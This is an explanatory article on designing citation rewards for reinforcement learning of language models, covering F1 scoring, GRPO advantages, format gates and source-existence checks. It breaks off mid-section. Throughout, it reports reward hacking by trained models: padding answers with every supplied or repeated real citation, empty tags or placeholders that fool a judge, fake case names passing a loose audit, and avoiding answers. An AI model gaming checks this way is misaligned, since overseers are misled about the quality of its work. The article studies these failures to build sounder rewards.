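# Rewards for correct citations: format, source-existence and citation-F1 checks in reinforcement learning

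## How a citation reward trains a model

A language model can answer a question from memory or from retrieved documents. The second method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program called a retriever searches a collection, such as Wikipedia or a body of statutes, for the passages that best match the question. The model receives the question and the numbered passages in its prompt and writes its answer from them.

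An inline citation is a marker in that answer, such as [2], that points to one of the passages. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) want a model to write a series of statements, each followed by the markers of the documents that support it, and to refuse to answer when the documents are insufficient. Models trained only to follow instructions often cite the wrong document, miss answers that the documents state outright, or refuse questions that the documents answer.

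Reinforcement learning is one way to correct such faults. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, a rule gives each answer a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A rollout is one sampled answer, or one full run of an agent that searches before it answers, and its score is the reward. A citation reward depends at least partly on the citations in the rollout.

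### Rewards that a program computes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, replaced that second model with a verification function and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For a prompt x and an answer y, the function is

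v(x, y) = α if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.

The tasks were mathematics problems with known final answers, and instructions where a short program can check whether the model followed them. Training maximises the average of v minus a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the starting model. α was 10. Adding the preference model's score to v made the results noisier.

The reward can be all or nothing, or it can be graded. *PaperSearchQA* (2026) describes graded versions, such as the proportion of tests passed, and most citation rewards have at least one graded part. In both cases the reward depends only on the final output, and nobody labels the intermediate steps.

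A reward is "verifiable" if a program can compute it by applying a stated rule to the output, without a person reading anything. This doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. The program can easily confirm that [2] is one of the supplied passages, but it is much harder to compute whether passage [2] supports the sentence that cites it.

### Precision, recall and F1

Many datasets label the right sources to cite for each question. These are the gold sources. Let C be the set of sources that a rollout cites and S the set of gold sources. Then

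precision = |C ∩ S| / |C|

recall = |C ∩ S| / |S|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where |C ∩ S| is the number of gold sources among the cited ones. Precision is the share of citations that are right, and it falls when a rollout cites too much. Recall is the share of the gold sources that the rollout cites, and it falls when a rollout cites too little. Precision has no value when a rollout cites nothing, so the designer has to set one by rule.

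F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average does. Suppose the prompt supplies five sources, two of them gold, and a rollout cites all five. Precision is 0.4 and recall is 1, so the ordinary average is 0.7 and F1 is 0.571. A rollout that cites all n supplied sources when k of them are gold has an F1 of 2k/(n + k). With ten sources and two gold ones, F1 is 0.333. The reward for citing everything therefore shrinks as the prompt supplies more non-gold sources, but it stays above zero if at least one source is gold.

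*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) used these formulas to compare cited document titles with gold titles on 7,405 questions that each require more than one document. Average citation F1 was 71.55%, while 53.53% of the answers were correct. F1 against gold sources measures the choice of sources, so a model can score well on it and still answer incorrectly.

### GRPO and the advantage

A training algorithm needs something to compare a reward with. A reward of 2.07 may be excellent for one question and poor for another. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops that network. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and compares each with the rest. The result of the comparison is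 the advantage. For rollout i with reward r_i,

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question; Sim and colleagues sampled 8.

GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout the same advantage. If an answer contains a good citation and a bad sentence, training therefore makes both more likely or both less likely. It can separate them only over many rollouts in which one appears without the other.

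The model also learns more from some groups than from others. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for pass-or-fail rewards the update equals σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, multiplied by a contrast between the passing and failing rollouts. This multiplier is largest when the group is evenly split and zero when all the rollouts pass or all fail. For a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous, so the model would learn nothing from them.

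Dividing by σ enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all rollouts pass or nearly all fail, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If seven rollouts out of eight pass, the one failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and each pass gets +0.38. To avoid this, a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

### Four rollouts, scored

The following example uses a three-part reward of the kind that Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, applied to Thai law. The prompt supplies five statutes, [1] to [5], and the gold sources are [2] and [4]. The reward has these parts:

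- a format check, which pays 1 if the output has all the required tags
- an existence check, which pays 0.5 if the prompt supplied every cited source
- citation F1 against the gold sources, which pays up to 1.

Each part of the reward has a gate, a rule that withholds it unless the previous check has passed. A rollout can earn at most 2.5.

| Rollout | Citations | Format | Existence | F1 | Total | Advantage |
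|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | [2], [4] | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | +1.14 |
| B | [1], [2], [3], [4], [5] | 1 | 0.5 | 0.571 | 2.071 | +0.70 |
| C | [2], [9] | 1 | 0 | withheld | 1.0 | −0.40 |
| D | [2], [4], but a closing tag is missing | 0 | withheld | withheld | 0 | −1.43 |

The mean of the four totals is 1.393 and the standard deviation is 0.972. Some software divides by G − 1 to compute the standard deviation, which gives 1.123 here. That shrinks all four advantages by the same proportion without changing their signs.

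Training on this group makes B more likely, because GRPO compares only total rewards and B's is well above the group's mean. B cites every statute it was given, which takes no judgement about which ones matter, and the three irrelevant citations lower its reward by only 0.429 out of 2.5.

D receives the heaviest penalty, although it chose the same sources as A. C cites a statute that was not in the prompt but receives a much smaller penalty. Because the advantage applies to every token, the update from D lowers the probability of the correct citations as well as the faulty ending. The update from A raises the probability of the same citations, so the net effect depends on how often the policy writes each kind of answer.

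A rollout's advantage depends as much on the other rollouts in its group as on its own score. If A is replaced with a second copy of B, the advantage of each B rises to +0.91, because the group no longer contains anything better. In a group with three copies of A, B's advantage is −1.73. In a group of four Bs, every advantage is zero, so nothing discourages the policy from citing everything. A policy that rarely produces an answer like A will therefore first learn to cite everything, and may have trouble unlearning this once all its rollouts look alike.

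### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without learning the behaviour it was meant to teach. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the proxy reward, which the training process measures, from the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor results on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if its expected value can never rise while the expected true reward falls.

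That condition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all randomised policies, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. A designer should therefore assume that any useful citation reward can be hacked in principle, and ask which hacks the policy is likely to find.

Suppose a policy starts out writing answers like rollout D and ends up writing answers like rollout B. Its reward rises from 0 to 2.071. Its tags have improved, but its choice of sources has got worse, since a reader now has to go through five statutes to find the two that matter. If the designer cares mainly about the choice of sources, the reward has risen while the answers have got worse in the way that matters most. A move from C to B is easier to defend, because B at least cites real statutes and includes both of the right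 ones.

A controlled experiment on logic puzzles provides evidence that a weak checker can cause hacking. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a rule that explains why some trains travel east, such as "trains with a red car go east". They trained two copies of one model with different checkers. The weaker checker tested only whether the output gave each train the right label, and the model trained with it drifted towards listing the trains one by one. The stricter checker renamed the trains before testing the output, so a real rule still passed but a list of names failed. The model trained with the stricter checker did not develop the shortcut.

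The causal evidence is thinner for citations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, built a scorer that uses only surface features of citations and never checks whether a source exists. It gave higher scores to the output of models with post-training (the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant) 86% of the time, and the number of citations accounted for the higher scores. Those models also invented far more sources when the prompt asked for citations. Naboulsi's answer to the title question is "possibly, but not proven". Plain instruction-following could explain the pattern, and unlike Helff and colleagues, Naboulsi did not change the reward during training.

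The obvious remedy is a stricter checker, such as a learned reward model or a language model as judge, but *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) points out that adding either one takes extra memory and computation throughout training.

### What there is to check in a citation

One citation raises four questions, and a good result on one of them says little about the others.

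To parse a citation, a program has to find the marker and decide which words it covers. The parser in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) recognises numbered references, footnotes and links. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. A different convention would attach different claims to the same source, which would change every later score.

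To test whether a cited source exists, a program compares the citation numbers with those of the supplied documents or, in open-ended search, looks up the source's address or identifier. Current models do well on this test. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, checked 4,863 citations that search agents gave for biomedical questions and found that only 0.7% led to no real paper.

In Jeong's study, 15.9% of the citations that led to a paper pointed to one that did not support the claim. One agent gave a roughly correct figure for a vaccine's efficacy but cited an ophthalmology study that never mentions vaccines. A language model acting as judge produced the 15.9% estimate, and a judge from a different model family estimated 10.6%.

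Onweller and colleagues found a wider gap in long research reports. For leading models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the linked pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. When they let GPT-5.4 make 150 tool calls instead of 2, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%, so an existence check would have missed almost all of the decline.

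A model may write an answer it already knows and then look for a passage to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and the model relied on that source to produce it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this by copying four words of a model's answer into a passage the model had not cited. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer and cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode.

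On questions based on Wikipedia, roughly one citation in seven moved in this way. The test is indirect because it measures how easily matching words attract a citation, and the model may not have relied on a source even if the citation to it did not move. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that had been trained with rewards for correct answers, and found no improvement over the model all three started from.

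The reward in the four-rollout example covers some of these questions better than others. The format check tests whether citations parse, and the existence check tests whether the cited sources exist. F1 against gold sources is a proxy for support, but it compares only source numbers, so rollout A would still earn 2.5 if it misstated what statute [2] provides. The reward doesn't depend on whether the policy used the statutes at all.

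## Checking the output format

To score the citations in a rollout, a program must first find the answer span (the text meant for the reader, as opposed to reasoning or search queries), the claims in that span, and the source identifiers attached to each claim. A format check tests whether the output is regular enough for the program to find all three.

### What the parser has to recover

The answer span is usually the text between an opening and a closing answer tag. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, splits the response into claims and pairs each claim with a set of citation identifiers. Each valid identifier points to a stored snippet of source text. The set may be empty, which isn't always a fault because some sentences need no citation.

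Identifiers are hard to parse because models don't always keep to the requested style. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), one family of models wrote bracketed lists of surnames and years, and another put the surname and the year in separate brackets, although the prompt forbade both styles. The parser could still read these citations because it searched only for the authors and years supplied in the prompt. It passed tests on fourteen citation styles, including tricky cases such as "In 2019, ...". The same approach suits any reward with a closed set of sources. A parser for numbered markers must also distinguish lists from ranges, since "[2, 4]" cites two sources and "[2–4]" cites three.

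When the parser finds nothing in the expected place, it can guess, repair the output or reject it. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning runs, recommends rejecting it. In one mathematics evaluation, the model's reasoning used up the 512-token limit before the final answer, and a fallback rule picked up an intermediate number, which made the trained model look broken. With a longer limit, the reasoning mode off and a parser that read only the marked answer, the trained model scored 90.5%, compared with 89.5% for the model it started from. A citation parser would make the equivalent mistake if it collected every bracketed number in the output, including those in the reasoning, where the model may mention [3] only to dismiss it.

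*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that writes fact-checking articles and then corrects mismatched and doubled brackets around its citations. If an article names a source without citing it, the system also adds that source to the citation set, so that it counts towards recall. The paper acknowledges that these repairs raise the citation scores without checking whether the sources support the text. In a training reward, correcting the brackets could be harmless, but adding sources would reward the policy for citations it never made.

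### All or nothing, or credit per tag

The simplest format check compares the whole output with a pattern and pays 1 or 0. A weak policy learns nothing from it while every rollout in a group fails. Sim and colleagues therefore add a score with partial credit:

tag count = (1 / |T|) × (number of tags in T that appear exactly once)

T contains four tags, which open and close the reasoning and the answer, so each is worth 0.25. A missing or repeated tag earns nothing. A rollout that fails the full format check keeps its tag-count reward but loses the rewards for its answer and citations. The same tag-count score appears in Open-R1, an open-source training library whose code *SATQuest* (2025) adapts.

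Suppose four rollouts all fail the full check, with three, three, two and none of the tags in place. An all-or-nothing check gives each an advantage of zero. The tag count gives advantages of +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63, which pushes the policy towards complete tags. Once most rollouts pass, the partial credit has little effect, because the passing rollouts all receive it in full. Adding the tag count to the rewards in the earlier four-rollout example gives rollout D 0.75 for its three good tags, but moves its advantage only from −1.43 to −1.49.

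A tag count doesn't measure order or content, so four tags in reverse order with nothing between them would score 1. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) adds a point for the right order and a bonus or deduction depending on whether the output starts and ends with the right tags. Neither addition checks the text inside the tags.

A format reward can also give partial credit for citations. The format score in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives 0.5 for answer tags, 0.2 for inline citations, 0.2 for reasoning blocks and 0.1 for a valid tool call. The citation check tests only whether the report has any citations, so a report with one gets the same 0.2 as a fully cited report, and a report with none can still score 0.8.

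### Bonus or gate

A format bonus pays for a well-formed output even if the answer is wrong. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, tested one on search agents, with a weight λ of 0.2 or 0.4 depending on the size of the model:

| | Well-formed | Malformed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Wrong answer | λ | 0 |

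The bonus helped base models, which have had no instruction training, more than instruction-tuned ones. A base model with 3 billion parameters improved its average accuracy on seven question sets from 0.303 to 0.389. Accuracy rose in five of the six comparisons that used base models and in three of the six that used instruction-tuned models. Jin and colleagues also found that a small λ had little effect and a very large one reduced final accuracy. If λ exceeded 0.5, a well-formed wrong answer would receive a higher reward than a malformed correct one.

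A large format bonus can teach a model to avoid useful actions that risk a format error. In *FrameThinker* (2025), a model answering questions about long videos could ask to see more frames, but each request risked such an error. When the format bonus was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model learned to answer immediately, even if it had to guess. The developers dropped the bonus. A citation reward could have the same effect, because each citation marker is another chance to make a format error.

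The alternative is to use the format check as a gate. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes the version common in search agents, which multiplies the answer reward by a format score of 0 or 1, so a wrong answer earns nothing for being well formatted. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), agents had to deliver files, and some wrote plain Markdown text under a Word file extension. A simulated user that read only the text still gave these files partial credit. The training reward collapsed after step 40 without a gate but rose steadily with one.

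One weakness of a gate is that a wrong answer and a missing answer both earn zero. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) rewarded search agents with word-overlap F1, which is computed from the words in the answer and a reference answer rather than from citations. The agents gradually stopped answering, while the answers they did give stayed about as accurate. Deducting 0.1 for a missing answer and 0.1 for a rollout with no search fixed this. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 0.429 with the deductions and 0.391 without them.

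### A small floor for well-formed wrong answers

A designer can instead separate wrong answers from missing ones by paying a little for any well-formed answer. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, compared three rewards, none of which scored citations:

- **F1 with a floor:** word-overlap F1, or 0.1 if F1 is zero and the format is valid
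- **F1 only**
- **Exact match only:** 1 if the answer matches a reference answer word for word after normalisation, otherwise 0.

They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, to search Wikipedia and answer questions that need two to four linked facts. GRPO sampled five rollouts per question. They ran each reward three times, changing only the random seed, which set the order of the data and the sampling of rollouts. The table gives exact-match accuracy averaged over seven question sets, using each run's best saved checkpoint from the first 180 steps. The untrained model scored 0.092.

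| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with a floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| F1 only | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Exact match only | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |

Exact match came last with every seed, even though accuracy here is measured by exact match. Jayadas and colleagues suggest that exact matches are so rare for a small model that most groups contain only zeros, but they didn't log the within-group variance, which would test this. The ranking is suggestive, since a reward named in advance would come last with all three seeds with a probability of 1 in 27 if the rewards made no difference. The runs also had different lengths, and in the longest one exact match recovered to 0.318.

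The floor made no clear difference to accuracy, which was 0.9 points higher than with plain F1 for two seeds and 1.0 point lower for the third. However, fewer rollouts ended without an answer. On the questions that need several facts, 5.0% did so when the reward had a floor, against 12.7% for F1 only and 22.8% for exact match. With seed 42, the floor raised the share of valid answers from 89.3% to 98.2% but accuracy by only 0.9 points, so most of the extra answers were wrong.

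The floor also inflated the training reward. At the first measurement, the exact-match rate was about the same under all three rewards (4.5% to 4.8%), but the average reward was 0.113 with the floor, 0.072 with F1 only and 0.045 with exact match. With seed 44, the floor run had the highest peak reward of the three but the lowest peak exact-match rate. A rising reward curve may therefore mean only that more wrong answers are well-formed.

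The formula's floor applies only when F1 is exactly zero. A 30-word answer that contains a one-word reference answer has an F1 of 0.065, so it earns less than a well-formed answer with no correct words. Giving well-formed answers the larger of F1 and 0.1 fixes this.

Plain F1 led models to stop answering in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, but it did not do so with these models, and nobody has yet explained the difference. A floor or a small deduction is a simple precaution, provided that the designer tracks accuracy separately.

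### "Better Call Reward": training with no format term

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model to produce citations without any check on format or correctness. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no questions from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. The prompt told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward was

1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × words

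where each count is measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped at 3 in either direction. They tested the model on 320 questions that it had not seen in training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Properly formatted answers | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy, all questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Accuracy when it answered | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per response | 0.056 | 0.609 |
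| Legal terms per response | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The missing answers account for the whole fall in accuracy, since 10.9% of 0.657 is 0.072. Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks, reaching zero on nine of them.

The cause was probably response length. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, but generation stopped at 256 tokens, which is far fewer than 308 words. The average response grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to 250 over the second half of training, and was exactly 256 by the end. The answer line came last, so responses cut off at the limit lost it.

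Sahoo and Shenk leave open whether the model learned not to commit to an answer or was still working towards one when it reached the length limit. Running the trained model again with a higher limit would help to settle this, but they have not done so. The model's higher accuracy when it did answer might suggest that it could still do the task, but that figure is based on about 35 answers. On a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, but the trained model gave only five answers, one of them correct.

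They also offer a proof that never answering is the best policy under such a reward. The proof assumes that a response can have the same citations, jargon and length with or without an answer line. If so, a long response earns the same reward with or without an answer, and only short answers earn less. The proof therefore explains why responses became long, but not why the model would avoid answering. The token limit explains the avoidance, because the tokens used for the answer line could have earned reward for length.

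#### The citation audit and the other diagnostics

Sahoo and Shenk checked the citations with a structural test. For citations to law reports, the test checks whether the volume, page and year fall in a possible range. For a bare case name, it checks only whether each party's name has at least three characters. On the 84-question set, they extracted 12 case names after training, 8 of them distinct, and all 12 passed. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times, and "Bowers v. Hardy" resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*.

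The result shows how easy the test is to pass, but not that the cases were invented. The extractor kept one word per party, so "Shoe v. Washington" is probably the real case *International Shoe v. Washington*. Only a search of a case database could show whether the cases exist.

Three other diagnostics compared the appearance of the responses with their correctness:

- The Confidence Theater Score rates how lawyerly a response looks, from 0 to 1. It depended almost entirely on length and started at 0.836, so it had little room to rise and ended at 0.982.
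- The Goodhart Divergence Metric is the correlation between the training reward and correctness over a moving window. It ended at −0.020, so the two were unrelated.
- The Regret Gap is the gain in training reward minus a rescaled gain in correctness. It ended at 1.097.

The Regret Gap is scaled using the first tenth of training and assumes that reward and correctness rise together then. In this run, accuracy on the 84 questions fell from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.333 at step 45 of 476, so the assumption looks wrong. The share of responses with a readable answer is a simpler warning sign and needs no gold labels.

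Sahoo and Shenk propose a penalty of at least 0.5 for a missing answer, or a reward for correctness. They also advise putting the answer first, capping the length reward below the token limit, and counting only citations that a database confirms. They tested none of these, and their experiment used one model, one seed and one set of weights. In Verma's experiment with an arithmetic puzzle, the same 256-token limit cut off every rollout. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens reduced the share cut off to about 3%, and the policy then learned to solve the puzzle.

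### Passing the check without a better answer

A format check stops teaching once every rollout passes it, and if the other parts of the reward are also equal, training stalls.

Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, recorded such a stall while training a small model to write social media posts about news articles. The reward was similarity to successful past posts, minus penalties for faults such as repetition. The posts and their rewards varied for about 80 steps. By step 100, the model was writing only the article's title, "URL:" and the link in all eight rollouts. The rewards were identical, so every advantage was zero.

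The model probably settled on a bare title and link because such posts avoided the penalties and scored higher than riskier ones, until the group contained nothing else. Krishnan and Evans describe this as a strategy in which the model found that zero variance was safe, but GRPO cannot reward a group for having no variance. A citation reward could produce the same result, because a title and a link are well-formed and point to a real source.

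As a remedy, they added a penalty for similar rollouts, but the model then began to repeat phrases within a post. With several penalties in place, the possible deductions exceeded the usual rewards of 0.1 to 0.8, and the model fell back on copying its instructions. They then cut the penalties by 60% to 75%. Their rule of thumb is that the penalties together should not exceed half of a typical positive reward.

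More crudely, a model can pass a format check with empty tags. *VideoBrain* (2026) reports this behavior, and *Dr. Free* (2026) gives a format score of zero unless the question and answer fields both contain text. Placeholder text satisfies that rule. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas and used an LLM judge to compare each idea with the abstract of a real paper. The model learned to write phrases such as "... the answer part ...". The judge filled in the missing idea itself, found that it matched the abstract and gave full marks. A format check can require a minimum length or reject known placeholders, but it cannot verify that the text is meaningful.

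### When the parser rejects a correct answer

Parsers can also reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers for mathematics reject 14% of correct responses on average, often because the answer is in an unexpected form. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a more flexible parser raised the measured accuracy of most of the trained models by 1.2 to 2.0 points, but one model gained 9.2 points because it often put correct answers in the wrong tag.

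In training, parsing errors push the policy towards whatever form the parser reads. This does no harm if that form can express the same thing, as when the parser rejects "[2, 4]" but accepts "[2][4]". But if the parser reads only the first marker after a sentence, a second citation adds no reward, so the policy has no incentive to cite two sources when a claim needs both.

The same effect can make training look more successful than it was. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) tested four published pairs of models, from before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, on multiple-choice questions in other subjects. With answer extractors from public code, most of which look first for an answer in a marked box, the average gain was 22.5 points. With a single extractor that also accepted answers stated in the text, the gain on the same outputs was 4.0 points. Lyu attributes 82% of the larger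 gain to format, because training had taught the models to put their answers in the box. A larger pair of models showed almost no effect of this kind.

A gain in citation F1 could arise in the same way, if training moves correct citations to positions the parser can read. Scoring stored outputs from before and after training with a second, more tolerant parser would show how much of the gain comes from better citations rather than formatting. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a test that needs no model outputs, in which known correct answers are rewritten in equivalent forms and the checker's rejections are counted. For citations, the test would take a correctly cited answer and change only the brackets, the separators, the order of the markers or their position relative to the full stop. The score should stay the same after each change.

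## Checking that each cited source exists

When the prompt or a search tool supplies the sources (a closed set), an existence check compares each cited identifier with that list and rarely makes mistakes. When the model cites from memory (an open set), the check searches an outside index and needs a rule for how closely a reference must match a record, so it can accept fake sources and reject real ones.

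### Closed set: comparing identifiers with a list

Let C be the set of identifiers that a rollout cites and P the set supplied in the prompt. Reward designs differ in how they score a rollout when some identifiers in C are not in P.

An all-or-nothing check gives a reward only if every cited identifier is in P. The Thai legal reward of Akarajaradwong and colleagues appears to work this way, since they list only 0 and 0.5 as its values. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to review papers and respond to reviews, gives +1 if the inline citations exactly match the output's own reference list and −1 if they don't. An invented source passes if it appears in both places, so the reward has a separate part for grounding in outside documents.

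A graded check pays the share of cited identifiers that are valid:

|C ∩ P| / max(1, |C|)

*Assembling the CREW* (2026) uses this formula to evaluate drafts of related-work sections. The denominator is at least 1, so a draft that cites nothing scores 0. *DR Tulu* uses the same kind of fraction in its training reward, counting each identifier once.

The number of sources a policy cites depends on whether the reward requires every citation to be valid or scores the fraction that are valid. Suppose each citation independently has a 95% chance of being valid. Five citations are all valid 77% of the time, but twenty are all valid only 36% of the time, so an all-or-nothing check favours short citation lists. The expected fraction is 0.95 in both cases, but a policy can raise the fraction by padding. One valid and one invalid citation score 0.5, and adding eight more supplied sources raises the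 score to 0.9. Padding is easy in a closed set because the policy can copy the identifiers from its prompt.

The designer also needs a rule for an empty citation list. Python's `all()` function returns true for an empty list, so an all-or-nothing check without such a rule can give full reward to an answer with no citations. A test that inline citations exactly match the reference list also passes when both are empty. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* limits the number of unique references, typically to between two and five, and penalises more than 3.5 citations per source.

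#### A heavy penalty for invalid markers

In *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, Pandya (2026) trained six models with 250 million to 7 billion parameters to answer in English and Hindi from numbered passages. The models first learned to imitate example outputs in three supervised stages, which covered translation, then English dialogue with citations, then dialogue in both languages. The fourth stage used GRPO with a reward of eight weighted parts. The largest weight in magnitude was −10, for a citation marker whose number exceeds the number of passages, such as [4] when the prompt has three. A correct citation had a weight of +5 and a wrong one −5.

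GRPO normalizes rewards by the group's standard deviation, so a penalty's size matters only relative to the other reward differences in the group. The table shows a hypothetical group of four rollouts in which only D has an invalid marker.

| Rollout | Reward from other parts | Advantage, no penalty | Advantage, penalty of 2 | Advantage, penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +0.90 | +1.51 | +0.82 |
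| B | 7 | −0.30 | +0.30 | +0.57 |
| C | 6 | −1.51 | −0.90 | +0.32 |
| D | 8 | +0.90 | −0.90 | −1.70 |

A penalty of 2 is enough to make D less likely. A penalty of 10 also makes C more likely, although C is the worst of the three valid rollouts, because the gap between D and those three is larger than the differences among them. The penalty has no effect in a group with no invalid markers.

The fourth stage added almost nothing in Pandya's experiment, possibly because few citation errors were left to penalise. Across the six models, it changed citation F1, the hallucination rate and the other main metrics by at most 0.008. Five of the models already had an English citation F1 of about 0.98 after the supervised stages. Pandya suggests this explanation and three others: the penalty for drifting from the starting model may have been too strong, the citation parts of the reward were mostly all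 or nothing, and 500 steps with four rollouts each produced only 2,000 answers to learn from. In five of the six models, the training reward also ended below its best value. Since no run used a lighter penalty, the experiment doesn't show whether a weight of 10 is too high.

The paper's subtitle refers to reducing hallucination to zero, but its hallucination rate is the share of responses with unsupported claims, as estimated by an entailment checker, and doesn't count invalid citation markers. The supervised stages brought the rate to zero. One model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, reached zero in English while citing nothing, and GRPO did not restore its citations. The bonus for correct citations could not help if no rollout in a group contained a correct citation.

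*DR Tulu* reports a similar result for a search agent. Its developers split one training run into two branches, one with the citation reward and one without, and the branches performed about equally well. That comparison removed the whole citation reward, including the parts that test support, so it is only weak evidence about the existence check alone. Jeong's search agents almost never cited a paper that did not exist, which also suggests that a competent agent would learn little from such a check. The check still takes little enough compute to keep as a safeguard, in case another part of the reward pushes the policy towards inventing identifiers.

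### Open set: matching a reference to a record

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, check citations of Chinese statutes that a model makes in its reasoning. For each citation, the program:

1. extracts the statute's name, its number and the text that the model attributes to it
2. compares that text with every statute in a database, using a model that scores similarity of meaning, and picks the closest
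3. accepts the citation only if the attributed text appears word for word in the official text, the number is the same, and the name is on a list of accepted names for that statute.

The reward is the share of citations that pass, or 0 if there are no citations. The check is stricter than an existence test, because a real statute fails if the model paraphrases it or gives the wrong number.

A strict test of each citation did not prevent the policy from exploiting the way the reward combines them. Hu and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on its main task rewards plus this check, and compared it with the model it started from:

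| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity score | 0.542 | 0.934 |
| Score for applying the right statutes | 0.667 | 0.669 |
| Statute citations per response | 3.18 | 12.46 |
| Mentions of each correct and relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 |

The model had learned to repeat real statutes. An answer with two real citations and two fake ones scores 0.5. Repeating one of the real citations eight more times raises the score to 0.83, even though both fake ones are still there.

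A rough calculation suggests that repeated citations could account for most of the rise in the score. Before training, the average answer had about 1.5 citations that failed the check. The same number of failures among 12.46 citations would give a score of about 0.88. (This treats the average of the scores as the score of all the citations pooled.) If each distinct statute counted only once, a policy could not raise its score through repetition, but it could still pad its answers with other real statutes. Hu and colleagues instead switched the check off once it stopped helping, which kept citations down to 4.27 per response.

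### A verifier for scholarly references

Goyal's 2026 Stanford student project, *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, used an existence check as almost the whole reward. Goyal wanted to find out whether a model without retrieval could learn to recall real references to medical papers.

The verifier looks up each reference in CrossRef and OpenAlex, two public indexes of scholarly work. If the reference has a DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication, the verifier looks that up first. A DOI that leads to a paper with the cited title scores 100, and one that leads to a different paper scores 50. If there is no DOI, or the lookup fails, the verifier searches by title and author and scores each candidate:

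score = (2t + a) / 3 + y + 0.3j

Here t, a and j are the similarities of the title, authors and journal, each from 0 to 100. The year bonus y is 40 for the exact year, 15 for one year off and 5 for two years off. A reference passes if the score is at least 70 and the title similarity is above 70.

Under this rule, a reference with a title similarity of 75, the right year, and entirely wrong authors and journal would score 90 and pass. Goyal reports that, in a test set of 47 references, the verifier accepted no fakes and rejected about 7.7% of the real ones. It accepted 35 references, which implies that only about nine were fakes. About nine correct rejections are weak evidence for Goyal's claim that the signal is "unspoofable", especially once training starts to favour whatever passes.

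#### The reward and the result

For a response with N references, of which V pass and I fail, the reward is

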